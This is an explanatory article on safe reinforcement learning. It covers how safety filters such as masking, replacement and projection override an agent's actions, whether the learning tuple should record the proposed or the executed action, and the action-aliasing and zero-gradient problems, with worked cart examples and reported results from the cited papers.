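# How policies learn and behave when a safety filter overrides their actions

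## What does a safety filter do to a learning agent?

A safety filter sits between a controller and the machine or program it controls. It checks every action the controller proposes and replaces any that fail the check. *Safety with Agency* (2025), a paper on driver assistance in motor racing, describes a supervisory scheme that continuously monitors a system and adjusts its planned actions when necessary to prevent a catastrophe. Researchers also use the terms shield, safety layer and safeguard for much the same thing.

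Safety filters are particularly appealing in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. They let the program keep experimenting while blocking fatal errors, such as driving a car off a cliff. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, counted 47 papers that attempt this with hard safety guarantees, for applications including drones, self-driving cars, power grids and robot arms. But when a filter overrides an action, the program learns from the consequences of an action it did not choose.

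### Reinforcement learning in brief

The learning program is the *agent*, and everything it acts on is the *environment*. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a delivery drone. The drone's position on a grid of cells is the *state*, and flying north, east, south or west are the *actions*. After each action, the wind may push the drone off course, the state changes, and the agent receives a number called the *reward*. The reward is positive when the package arrives, negative for a collision, and slightly negative for every step, so detours reduce the total reward.

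The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions, and is now usually a neural network. Learning means adjusting the policy to maximize reward over time, usually measured by the *return*, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

Many algorithms also train a *critic*, an estimate Q(s, a) of the return when the agent takes action a in state s and continues from there. After each step, the algorithm moves this estimate towards the reward it just received plus γ times the critic's value for the best action in the next state. Suppose the critic's estimate for flying north is 5, the step brings a reward of 1, the best action in the new cell has a value of 6, and γ is 0.9. The algorithm then raises its estimate from 5 towards 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4.

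*On-policy* algorithms learn only from steps that the current policy produced. *Off-policy* algorithms can also use steps from an older policy, a person or another program. A filter blurs this distinction because it replaces some of the policy's actions before they reach the environment, and it is then unclear whether the training record should contain the policy's action or the filter's replacement.

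None of this machinery ensures safety. A policy starts out more or less random and improves only if the agent *explores*, that is, tries actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Subtracting a lot of reward for every crash does not help at the start because, as Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) point out in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, the agent has to crash often enough for the penalty to affect the policy. Könighofer and colleagues add that even an agent that has stopped exploring, and always takes the action it estimates to be best, has no guarantee of safety.

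### Proposed and executed actions

Suppose a cart near an edge takes a speed command u between 0 and 1 at each step, and any command above 0.4 sends it over. A filter caps the command at 0.4, so the cart moves at 0.3 if the policy outputs 0.3, but at 0.4 if the policy outputs 0.9. The *proposed action* is what the policy outputs, and the *executed action* is what reaches the cart. An *override*, also called an intervention, occurs when the two differ.

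In general the executed action is a function of the state and the proposal:

executed action = F(s, a)

For the cart at the edge, F(s, u) = min(u, 0.4). F takes the state s as an input because a command of 0.9 may be harmless a few metres back from the edge.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, treat this function as part of the environment. If f(s, a) is the next state of the real system, then f(s, F(s, a)) is the next state of a new "safe system" that accepts any action and in which dangerous commands have harmless effects. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can train on the safe system without modification. Dalal and colleagues instead make F part of the agent by attaching it to the policy as its last layer. The cart moves identically under both descriptions, but when F is part of the policy, the learning algorithm can compute how a change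 in the proposed action would change the executed action.

### Masking, replacement and projection

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a filter into a monitor that tests the proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe from its current state, and an intervention scheme that determines what happens when the test fails. Krasowski and colleagues write the test as a function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the filter can verify that the action is safe and 0 otherwise. In the filters they study, φ may reject a safe action but never accepts an unsafe one. They then sort filters by what happens to the action.

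*Masking* removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses. When the actions form a finite list, the filter sets the probability of each unsafe one to zero and scales up the rest:

π_masked(a | s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) / (total probability of the safe actions under π)

A policy that gives three actions the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 ends up with 0, 0.6 and 0.4 if the likeliest of them is unsafe. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with a wrapper around the environment, which gives the agent a yes-or-no mask over its actions at every training step. A continuous command like the cart's offers no list to cross out, so Krasowski and colleagues shrink the whole action range onto the safe range. On the cart, u would become 0.4u. (Strictly, their version requires the two ranges to share a midpoint, and the cart's do not.)

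With *replacement*, the policy can propose any action, and if the proposal fails the test, the filter executes a substitute that need not resemble it. The substitute can be a fixed failsafe, such as stopping, or a random draw from the safe actions. If the failsafe is stopping, a proposal of 0.41 leaves the cart at rest.

*Projection* picks the safe action closest to the proposal, usually by minimizing the squared distance between the two. The cap on the cart is a projection that turns both 0.41 and 0.9 into 0.4. Krasowski and colleagues note that the agent tries actions on the boundary of the safe set disproportionately often, because unsafe proposals are moved there. The advantage of projection is smoothness. A filter that switches to its fallback only at the last moment is in principle the least restrictive, but Wang and colleagues warn that it can make the machine jerk back and forth when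 the controller keeps steering towards the boundary.

Masking restricts the agent's options before it chooses an action, while replacement and projection change unsafe actions after the choice. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, call these approaches *preemptive* and *post-posed*. A post-posed shield works even on an agent that has finished training, since the agent needs no information about the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit several actions to a post-posed shield in order of preference, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one.

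Könighofer and colleagues find masking simple to add when the learning algorithm already has a masked version, as several popular ones do, and awkward when it doesn't. Overwriting an action is generally easy, but doing it carelessly can slow exploration and disturb the link between an action and its reward.

### Where filters come from

*Logical shields* start from a rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or never happen. An algorithm then uses a simplified model of the environment to work out which actions comply with the rule. The guarantee depends on that model, and Könighofer and colleagues note that the shield cannot prevent a danger the model omits.

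A water tank example from Alshiekh and colleagues illustrates such a computation. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The algorithm treats this as a game against an environment that may always make the worst move. The shield must therefore forbid opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow add 6 litres, and the highest safe level is 99. A test that looked only one second ahead would allow the valve to open at 95 litres, and the level could then reach 101 before the valve was allowed to close.

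Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on the tank, on robots in two small grid worlds, on a simulated car driving around a block and on the Atari submarine game Seaquest. The shielded agents broke no rules and did at least as well at their tasks as the unshielded ones, while the unshielded car was still hitting walls at the end of training. The conditions were favorable, since the shield had an exact model of the environment in the grid worlds, and every shield whose computing time they report took at most two seconds to build.

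*Control barrier functions* come from control engineering. The designer looks for a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its boundary, and the filter permits only actions under which h does not fall too fast as it approaches zero. Finding a valid h is the hard part. Wang and colleagues treat control barrier functions together with reachability analysis, which computes for each state how far from failure the best possible control could keep the system.

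*Predictive filters* plan while the agent acts. At every step, Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter searches for a short plan whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one and which ends in a set of states known to be safe. If it finds none, it follows the rest of the last plan it found.

*Learned safety estimates* replace the engineer's model with one fitted to data, but lose the proof of safety. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014), for example, a risk function detects when a robot has entered unfamiliar states, and a known baseline behaviour brings it back.

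Human overseers can also act as the safety filter. Alshiekh and colleagues review work in which a teacher, usually a person, supplies a safe action whenever the teacher or the learner thinks one is needed. They regard their own shield as a teacher of this kind that intervenes only when necessary.

The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues is the standard example of a learned estimate, and its arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. Let c(s) be a measured quantity that must stay below a limit C, such as a temperature. A small neural network g takes the state as input and estimates how strongly each component of the action will move that quantity in one step:

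c(next state) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a

The layer then looks for the smallest change to the action that keeps the prediction below C. If only one limit is in play at a time, the solution is a formula:

λ = max(0, (g · a + c − C) / (g · g)), and the executed action is a − λg

For the cart, let c be the distance it has rolled towards the edge. Currently c = 0, C = 0.4 and g = 1. A proposal of 0.9 gives λ = 0.5 and an executed command of 0.4. A proposal of 0.3 makes the fraction negative, so λ = 0 and the command passes unchanged.

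To fit g, Dalal and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes of random actions per task before any reinforcement learning began. A network with ten hidden neurons was enough. Using data from episodes that repeated a single random action made g's predictions more accurate but the safety layer worse, apparently because such data explore less. They tested the layer on four simulated tasks. One of them, Ball-1D, is similar to the cart task. A ball on a line from 0 to 1 follows a moving target using velocity commands, and the episode ends if the ball leaves the line. The layer held the ball between 0.1 and 0.9, leaving a margin of 0.1 at each end.

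With the layer, there were no violations in any of the four tasks over ten training runs each. When a penalty near the walls replaced the layer, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation at each of the six penalty margins tested. This is a strong result for such a simple method, but the tasks suit it. The layer looks one step ahead, and Dalal and colleagues say they rely on physical systems in which a correction over one or a few steps is enough. That assumption could fail in cases like the valve that must stay open for three seconds. Krasowski and colleagues therefore classify the method's guarantees as probabilistic rather than hard.

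### Two tasks for the cart

We now give the cart one of two tasks. In case A the reward is −(executed u − 0.2)², so the best command is 0.2, well inside the safe range. In case B the reward is −(executed u − 0.7)², which favours moving towards the edge. Neither reward includes a penalty for falling, so only the filter keeps the cart from falling.

| Proposed u | Executed u | Reward in case A | Reward in case B |
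|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.04 | −0.09 |

An agent that learns case A well no longer needs the filter, because it proposes 0.2, which the cap doesn't change. In case B, the reward rises as the proposed action increases up to the cap, then stays flat for any proposal above it.

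### Safety in training, in use and afterwards

"Safe" can mean several things, and a method may provide one kind of safety without the others. A filter most directly provides safety during training, which matters when the agent learns on real equipment or among people. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs*, which studies agents that observe only part of the state, reports that exploration was safe only when the agent had a shield.

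Someone who trains a policy in a simulator, where crashes do no harm, may care only about safety during deployment, with the filter in place. The shield in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) acts at deployment, where it replaces any action it cannot verify as safe with a proven fallback. The policy can then propose any action, provided that the filter is correct and stays on.

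Safety without the filter is much harder to achieve than safety with it. A cart policy that proposes 0.9 is safe behind the cap but goes over the edge once the cap is removed. Alshiekh and colleagues do not claim that policies trained with their post-posed shields are safe without them. These shields have to remain active after learning because the finished policy may still contain unsafe actions.

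A safety filter can also reduce the agent's reward. In one of Könighofer and colleagues' drone experiments, a shield that tolerated no risk sent the drone the long way around a building, and its final reward was lower than under shields that accepted a 3 or 5 percent risk of collision within 20 steps. Some of that loss comes from the strictness of the rule and would remain under any method that obeyed it. In case B, no safe command earns more than −0.09, with or without a filter, so staying off the edge lowers the best possible reward by 0.09.

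## Should the agent learn from the action it proposed or the one that was executed?

After every step, a reinforcement learning algorithm stores a *learning tuple* of the state, the action, the next state and the reward. After an override, the action entry could be either the proposed action or the executed one. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to fill the tuple. The table shows them for the cart in case A, where the best command is 0.2, the policy proposes 0.9, and the filter caps the command at 0.4.

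| What the tuple records | Krasowski and colleagues' name | Tuple for the cart |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | naive | (s, 0.9, s′, −0.04) |
| Proposed action with penalty | adaption penalty | (s, 0.9, s′, −0.29) |
| Executed action | safe action | (s, 0.4, s′, −0.04) |
| Both | both | (s, 0.9, s′, −0.29) and (s, 0.4, s′, −0.04) |

In every row, s′ is the state the cart actually reached. The penalty here is the square of the correction, (0.9 − 0.4)² = 0.25, though a fixed amount per override is also possible. If the policy proposes 0.3, the filter does nothing and all four methods store the same tuple. The choice of method therefore matters only when the filter overrides an action, but some trained policies described below trigger the filter on more than 80 percent of steps.

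Krasowski and colleagues list 17 general-purpose methods that replace or project unsafe actions. Six train on the proposed action with a penalty, five on the proposed action alone, and two on the executed action. The other four use a special algorithm, filter only after training, or have no training tuple listed. The two that use the executed action include the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues, who also suggested storing both the proposed-action and executed-action tuples to get more information from each override.

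The proposed and executed actions are the same when a filter masks a finite list of actions, because the policy can only choose safe ones, but they can differ when the filter shrinks a continuous range. If the cart's filter multiplies every command by 0.4, an output of 0.5 moves the cart at 0.2. Recording 0.2 as the action in the tuple would be misleading, because an output of 0.2 moves the cart at 0.08. Masking methods therefore record the policy's own output.

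### Why on-policy learning needs the proposed action

On-policy algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) and A2C (advantage actor-critic) sample an action from the policy, compare the outcome with what the critic expected, and make that action more or less likely. The basic update is

∇J = E[ Ψ · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

J is the expected return, ∇ is the derivative with respect to the policy's parameters, and E is an average over many steps. Ψ is positive if the outcome was better than expected and negative if it was worse. The formula assumes that a is the action the policy sampled. If the tuple contains a different action, the algorithm adjusts that action's probability even though the policy didn't choose it.

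The cart shows how much damage this can do. Suppose that only the immediate reward counts and that the policy draws its proposals from a bell curve with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.2. The average reward in case A is then about −0.036, because a few proposals fall below 0.4 and earn more than −0.04. A proposal of 0.9 is slightly worse than average, with Ψ of about −0.004. For a bell curve, the update moves the mean in proportion to

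Ψ · (a − 0.6) / 0.2²

With the proposed action in the tuple, this is −0.004 × 7.5 = −0.03, so the mean correctly falls towards 0.2. With the executed action, it is −0.004 × (−5) = +0.02, so the mean rises, because the algorithm treats 0.4 as a poor choice and moves the policy away from it in the wrong direction. Proposals below 0.4 still produce correct tuples, so the mean falls over many samples, but only about a third as fast as it should.

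A replacement filter that stops the cart distorts the update more. Stopping also earns −0.04, so Ψ is the same, but the tuple now contains an action of 0, which makes the factor multiplying Ψ −15 instead of −5. Averaged over all proposals, the mean now rises, and the policy gets steadily worse. When the filter moves an action further, the policy was less likely to choose the result, and recording it in place of the proposed action distorts the update more.

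The agent could instead learn from the executed action, using the probability that the policy and filter together assign to it. In this example, about 84 percent of the proposals end up at exactly 0.4, so the combined policy has a spike there instead of a smooth curve. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* that the probabilities of a projected policy generally have no closed form.

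Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, found a way around this. They showed that simple corrections keep the policy gradient unbiased, meaning correct on average, when a filter projects the actions. In Markgraf and colleagues' notation, adapted to the cart's, the result is

∇J = E[ Ψ(s, F(s, a)) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Ψ measures the outcome of the executed action F(s, a), while the logarithm contains the probability of the proposed action a. So an algorithm can compute Ψ from the executed action, but it has to adjust the probability of the proposed one.

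### What an off-policy critic can learn from each action

An off-policy algorithm can store either tuple, because it can train the critic on steps from any source and both tuples are accurate. The tuple with 0.9 correctly describes how a cart with a cap responds to that command, and the tuple with 0.4 is correct with or without the cap. However, the gaps in what the critic learns depend on which tuple the algorithm stores.

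A critic trained only on executed actions has no data on commands above 0.4 near the edge, so its value for 0.9 is an extrapolation. In case A the reward falls between 0.2 and 0.4, so the critic would probably continue the downward slope and rate 0.9 poorly, which does no harm. In case B the reward rises up to 0.4, and the same extrapolation would rate 0.9 above every safe command. The policy would then propose 0.9, and the filter would cap it. The new tuple would again contain 0.4, so more experience of this kind would never correct the estimate.

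These unfounded estimates can also spread, because each update uses the critic's value for the policy's action in the next state. If the policy would propose 0.9 there, the algorithm must first pass 0.9 through the filter and use the critic's value for the filtered action, 0.4. Otherwise, the unfounded value for 0.9 would enter the estimates for earlier states. Markgraf and colleagues include this filtering step when their critic learns from executed actions. Similarly, with masking, when DQN (deep Q-network), a standard algorithm for finite lists of actions, looks for the best action in the next state, it should consider only the safe ones.

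A critic trained on proposed actions avoids both problems because it has data on every action the policy tries and already includes the filter's effect. Gros and colleagues found that projection generally disrupts Q-learning, which includes DQN, but that a simple alternative fixes this. As Krasowski and colleagues describe the result, Q-learning needs no modification if it trains on the proposed action.

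Learning from the proposed action also has a drawback. In case A, the critic learns that 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 all earn −0.04, so it has no basis for preferring an action closer to safety. This loss of information is called *action aliasing*. A penalty on corrections counters it by lowering the three rewards to −0.05, −0.13 and −0.29. None of the four tuples shows what would happen if the cart actually moved at 0.9.

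### The filter as environment and the filter as policy

The choice of tuple is closely related to whether the filter is described as part of the environment or part of the policy, as discussed in the previous section. Markgraf and colleagues call the first description *safe environment RL* (SE-RL) and the second *safe policy RL* (SP-RL), and worked out when the difference affects learning.

With the filter as environment, the critic estimates the return that follows a proposal:

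Q_env(s, a) = expected return after proposing a in state s

The learning algorithm contains no information about the filter, and the critic has to pick up its effects from the data. The proposed action is the natural entry for the tuple. With the filter as policy, the critic estimates the return that follows an executed action:

Q_pol(s, F(s, a)) = expected return after executing F(s, a) in state s

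If we count only the immediate reward in case A, Q_env(s, 0.9) and Q_pol(s, 0.4) are both −0.04. Q_pol has no meaningful value at 0.9 because the cart never executes that command.

Treating the filter as part of the environment works with almost any filter, including a random one. Krasowski and colleagues show that if the filter replaces unsafe actions with random safe ones, the agent is learning in a new environment, where every unsafe proposal has the average result of the possible replacements. If the cart's filter drew a command at random between 0 and 0.4, every unsafe proposal would earn about −0.013 on average in case A, which is better than the −0.04 for proposing the safe command 0.4. Until the policy finds commands closer to 0.2, it may do best by proposing an unsafe command and having the filter replace it.

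Treating the filter as part of the policy also requires the algorithm to calculate how the executed action changes with the proposed one. Markgraf and colleagues therefore study projection, where this calculation is usually possible.

### The best achievable return is the same

Markgraf and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that the two models have the same optimal value function, meaning that the highest achievable expected return from any starting state does not depend on which model the designer uses.

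The proof starts from the sequence of events in a single step:

state → proposed action → executed action → next state and reward

Both models contain this whole sequence, but one places the boundary between agent and environment after the proposed action and the other places it after the executed action. Moving the boundary doesn't change the probability of any next state or reward, so a given policy earns the same return in both models.

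The last step of the proof is to show that the filter-as-policy model cannot earn a higher return than the filter-as-environment model. Every action executed in the filter-as-policy model is safe, and the filter leaves safe proposals unchanged, so an agent in the filter-as-environment model could propose the same actions and earn the same return. The proof assumes that the safe actions form a convex set, which guarantees that each unsafe proposal has only one nearest safe action.

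The theorem doesn't establish whether an algorithm will find a policy that achieves this return. Markgraf and colleagues say it offers limited practical guidance, since algorithms rarely find optimal policies when states and actions are continuous.

### When the updates are identical

A second result, Lemma 1, concerns what happens during learning. It applies to stochastic policies, which sample their actions, when the critic estimates only the value v(s) of a state and not the value of each action. A2C is such an algorithm. It builds Ψ from terms of the form

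r + γ v(s′) − v(s)

Each term is the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value the critic assigned to the current state. A2C adds up these terms over the following steps, giving less weight to later ones. The sum contains no action, so it is the same whether the designer treats the action as 0.9 or 0.4. An action enters the update only through log π(a | s), and by the result of Gros and colleagues, this is the proposed action in both models.

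All the numbers in the two calculations are therefore the same, so if training starts from the same parameters, the two models produce identical policies after every update. Markgraf and colleagues trained A2C under both models on a pendulum, a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), a navigation task and a building's energy system. As expected, the two versions had the same return on every task (−66.09 on the quadrotor, for example) and the same number of overrides.

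For these algorithms, building the filter into the policy brings no benefit. But the lemma does not cover every stochastic policy. Markgraf and colleagues analyze only algorithms that follow directly from the basic policy gradient formula. They leave out PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular off-policy algorithm, because both have additional features that would require separate derivations.

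### Why deterministic policies differ

A deterministic policy always outputs the same action in a given state, so there is no probability to raise or lower. Algorithms such as TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) instead ask the critic whether a slightly larger or smaller action would be better, and shift the policy's output accordingly. This requires a critic that takes an action as input, and the two models then give different formulas:

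Filter as environment: ∇J = E[ ∇π(s) · ∇Q_env(s, a) ]

Filter as policy: ∇J = E[ ∇π(s) · ∇F(s, a) · ∇Q_pol(s, F(s, a)) ]

∇π(s) is how the proposal changes with the policy's parameters. ∇Q is the slope of the critic with respect to the action, and ∇F is the slope of the filter, which measures how far the executed action moves when the proposal moves.

In case A, the policy proposes 0.9 for the cart and the filter changes it to 0.4. The slope of Q_pol at 0.4 is −2 × (0.4 − 0.2) = −0.4, which correctly indicates that a lower command would be better. But the slope of the filter at 0.9 is zero, because the filter also changes 0.89 and 0.91 to 0.4. The product of the two slopes is therefore zero, and the policy doesn't change.

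An exact Q_env would be no better, because it has the same value for every proposal above 0.4, so its slope there is also zero. But a learned critic is never exact. A neural network that has to fit a curve below 0.4 and a flat line above it may leave some slope in the flat part, which can be enough to move the policy. Markgraf and colleagues point out that an imperfect critic can therefore help when the filter is treated as part of the environment. When the filter is treated as part of the policy, the zero slope comes from the filter itself, so an inaccurate critic cannot remove it.

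They trained TD3 under both models, with seven training runs per version. Returns closer to zero are better:

| Task | Filter as environment | Filter as policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −26.5 |

The filter-as-policy version did slightly better on the pendulum and clearly worse on the other three tasks, where several of its runs failed to converge. Its returns on the quadrotor had a standard deviation of about 17, and returns varied a lot in general, so the exact differences are less reliable evidence than the failed runs, which fit the explanation above. Training also took between 3.6 and 12 times as long, because the algorithm had to differentiate through the projection at every update. These results are for the unmodified methods. With extra terms that push unsafe proposals back towards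 the safe range, the filter-as-policy version can match or outperform the other version.

The simplest option for someone who already has a working algorithm is to leave the filter in the environment and record the proposed action. This requires no changes to the algorithm and has no disadvantage for A2C.

### How the four tuples compare in practice

Krasowski and colleagues tested all four tuples on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They used TD3, SAC, DQN, and PPO with continuous and with discrete actions, and trained each configuration ten times. Every filter used the same set of safe states, so differences in strictness could not explain the results.

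The methods differ more clearly on the quadrotor, which is the harder task. The table gives the average reward of the trained policies over 30 test episodes with the filter still in place. Rewards closer to zero are better. "Replacement" here means a random safe action.

| Algorithm | Filter | Proposed | Proposed with penalty | Executed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | Replacement | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.43 | −0.36 |
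| PPO, continuous | Projection | −0.31 | −0.33 | −0.44 | −0.39 |
| PPO, finite list | Replacement | −0.13 | −0.11 | −0.42 | −0.38 |
| PPO, finite list | Projection | −0.34 | −0.24 | −0.44 | −0.35 |
| TD3 | Replacement | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.21 |
| TD3 | Projection | −0.25 | −0.22 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| SAC | Replacement | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.16 |
| SAC | Projection | −0.20 | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.20 |

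Learning from the executed action gives the worst results in all four PPO rows, as the cart calculation would suggest. After training, the filter still overrode these policies on 68 to 86 percent of steps. With the finite list and random replacement, the override rate was 82 percent for the executed action and 2 percent for the proposed one. The "both" method, which mixes executed actions with penalized proposals, falls between the two in every PPO row.

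The choice hardly matters for the off-policy algorithms. Scores for TD3 and SAC differ by at most 0.04 between tuples, and DQN scores between −0.05 and −0.09 with every tuple under replacement and projection. These algorithms use the stored action only to train the critic. They update the policy by evaluating actions that the current policy would choose, so a stored action from another source doesn't corrupt that update the way it does for PPO.

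The pendulum results were similar. Most configurations learned to balance it with almost no overrides, but PPO with a finite list and projection scored −0.52 when it learned from the executed action and −0.15 when it learned from the proposed one.

Krasowski and colleagues also averaged the training curves over all five algorithms. On the quadrotor, learning from the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the lowest override rate under both replacement and projection. They also report that learning from the executed action helps with projection and hurts with replacement, probably because replacement changes the action more. In the final test scores, however, the executed action helps with projection only for some algorithms. It beats the proposed action for TD3 and DQN, and for SAC by only 0.01, but does worse for both versions of PPO, so the type of algorithm seems to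 matter more than the type of filter.

Krasowski and colleagues advise using the penalty where possible and the executed action only with off-policy algorithms. Theory and experiment both support limiting the executed action to off-policy algorithms. The case for the penalty is less certain. The penalty did not produce the best score in every row, and both tasks reward the agent for staying near a target in the middle of the safe region, so avoiding overrides also helps the agent earn reward. Krasowski and colleagues warn that on other tasks the penalty may need careful tuning or could fail altogether.

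### How the filter types compare

All the filters prevented safety violations. On the quadrotor, the continuous versions of PPO, TD3 and SAC had violation rates of 94 to 96 percent when tested without a filter, and their rewards were between −0.86 and −0.90. PPO with a finite list of actions learned to stay safe without a filter, and its reward of −0.11 matched that of its best filtered version.

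Averaged over the five algorithms, replacement earned more reward during training than projection or masking, and its policies relied less on the filter. The difference in overrides was largest for SAC. When SAC trained on proposed actions, the filter intervened on 5 percent of test steps with random replacement and 52 percent with projection. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that projection does worse because it moves an unsafe action only as far as the boundary of the safe set, which often leaves the system in a state with few safe actions. A few unsafe proposals in a row can then leave the agent with almost no options.

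The ranking of filters varied by algorithm. Masking was the best for TD3, with a reward of −0.16, and the worst for continuous PPO, with −0.43. Neither kind of replacement was consistently better. A fixed failsafe controller did better than random safe actions for continuous PPO when it learned from the proposed action (−0.27 against −0.39), but worse for the version with a finite list of actions (−0.34 against −0.13).

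Krasowski and colleagues recommend a failsafe with a penalty, which is simple and was among the best methods in their tests. They advise against projection unless the designer already has a control barrier function or a predictive controller to build on. Small numerical errors sometimes left the projection with no solution, so they still needed a failsafe controller or an earlier solution to fall back on.

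## Why can a filter hide from the agent that its action was unsafe?

As the previous section showed, action aliasing gives every proposal from 0.4 to 1 the same reward of −0.04 in case A. Without the filter, a command of 0.9 would send the cart over the edge, and the agent would receive a large penalty if the reward penalized falls. Because the filter prevents the fall, the agent never receives that evidence that its action was unsafe.

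Aliasing also occurs without projection. If the filter stops the cart instead of capping its speed, every unsafe proposal leads to a command of 0, so 0.41 and 0.9 again look identical. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) points out that once such a fallback takes over, the executed action no longer depends on the policy.

### Which proposals look the same

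For projection, Markgraf and colleagues describe exactly which actions the filter merges. Take a point b on the boundary of a convex set of safe actions. The *normal cone* at b contains every direction n for which

n · (a − b) ≤ 0 for every safe action a

Such a direction points away from the safe set, at an angle of at least 90° to every line from b into the set. Markgraf and colleagues state in Lemma 2 that the filter projects every unsafe action b + ζn, with ζ > 0, to b. These actions therefore all have the same effect on the environment and the same expected reward. On the cart, b is 0.4, every other safe command is below it, and the cone covers every command above it.

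With more than one command, the agent loses only part of the information. Suppose a machine takes two commands, u₁ and u₂, and the filter keeps their sum at or below 0.8. If a proposal exceeds that limit, projection subtracts the same amount from each command until the sum is 0.8. The proposals (0.6, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.7) both become (0.5, 0.3), while (0.9, 0.3) becomes (0.7, 0.1). So the agent can still learn how best to divide the allowed total between the two commands, but it can't learn that its proposals exceed the limit, or by how much.

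The filter hides more information when it maps proposals to a corner of the safe set. If it instead caps each command at 0.4 separately, every proposal with both commands above 0.4 becomes (0.4, 0.4). These proposals fill a whole region rather than a line, so a small change to one of them in any direction has no effect on the executed action.

### A flat critic or a zero gradient

When the filter is part of the environment, an accurate critic gives the same value to all actions that the filter replaces with the same safe action. The policy therefore has no slope to follow among those actions. Markgraf and colleagues call this a *flat-lining critic*.

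Stochastic policies have the same problem, though they can sometimes escape by chance. In the previous section's bell-curve example, about 16 percent of the proposals fell below 0.4, so the policy could learn that lower commands earn more. With a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, only about 3 proposals in 100,000 fall below 0.4. Nearly every proposal then earns the average reward, which gives the policy almost nothing to learn from.

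When the filter is the last layer of the policy, the critic sees only executed actions and has no flat region. The problem moves to the *Jacobian* of the filter, the table of slopes that gives the change in each executed command for a small change in each proposed one. Gros and colleagues derived this table for projections. For the shared budget it is

M = [ ½ −½ ; −½ ½ ]

Suppose the critic's slopes at (0.5, 0.3) are (−0.4, 0), meaning a lower u₁ would be better. Multiplying by M gives (−0.2, +0.2), so the policy lowers u₁, raises u₂ by the same amount and stays just as far over budget. If the slopes are (−0.4, −0.4), the product is zero. M is *rank-deficient*, meaning it passes on changes in one independent direction instead of two. Where the constraints block every direction, as at a corner or on the capped cart, every entry of M is zero.

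In *Escaping from Zero Gradient*, Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021) gave this second form its usual name, the *zero-gradient* problem, and measured it on a simulated bike-sharing system. The policy had to distribute 150 bikes among five stations that hold at most 35 each, and a projection layer corrected allocations that broke the limits. The gradient was never zero at the layer's output but was mostly close to zero at its input, so the layer was blocking the signal, and the policy barely improved. Lin and colleagues expect the problem to be worst early in training, when an untrained network is likely to propose actions far outside the permitted set.

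As the previous section explained, an inaccurate critic can soften the first form but not the second. Whether the inaccuracy helps probably depends on the task. A neural network tends to round off the sharp corner at 0.4 and carry some of the slope from the safe side into the flat region. That slope is −0.4 in case A, which would pull an unsafe proposal back, and +0.6 in case B, which would push it further out.

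Markgraf and colleagues also show that the inaccuracy may not be enough. They fixed the quadrotor in a single state, trained a critic on random actions and let a policy follow the critic's gradient for 50 steps. Without a filter, the policy reached the best safe action. When the filter was treated as part of the environment, the policy settled on an unsafe action, and projecting that action did not give the best safe one. When the filter was treated as part of the policy, the policy did not move perpendicular to the boundary and also missed the best action. In a similar test on the navigation task, the filter-as-policy version got stuck at a corner of the safe set.

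### Charging for corrections

The usual remedy when the filter is part of the environment is the squared correction penalty from the previous section, multiplied by a weight w that sets how much a correction costs:

new reward = r − w · ‖a − F(s, a)‖²

For the cart in case A, the new reward is

−(u − 0.2)² for u up to 0.4, and −0.04 − w(u − 0.4)² above

The slope above 0.4 was zero and is now −2w(u − 0.4). With w = 1, the slope at a proposal of 0.9 is −1, so the policy lowers its proposal. Below 0.4, the slope comes from the task reward, which leads the policy to a command of 0.2.

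The penalty's slope shrinks as the proposal approaches 0.4, so a policy that followed the exact slope in small steps would approach 0.4 but never pass it. In practice, a stochastic policy samples some commands below 0.4 and a learned critic smooths the corner at 0.4, so the proposal normally drops below it. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts the distance instead of its square, so its penalty has a constant slope up to the boundary.

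In case B, the new reward is −(u − 0.7)² up to 0.4 and −0.09 − w(u − 0.4)² above. It rises until 0.4 and then falls, so the best proposal is exactly 0.4 for any positive w. The policy now proposes a safe action, but without the filter, the slightest overshoot would take the cart over the edge.

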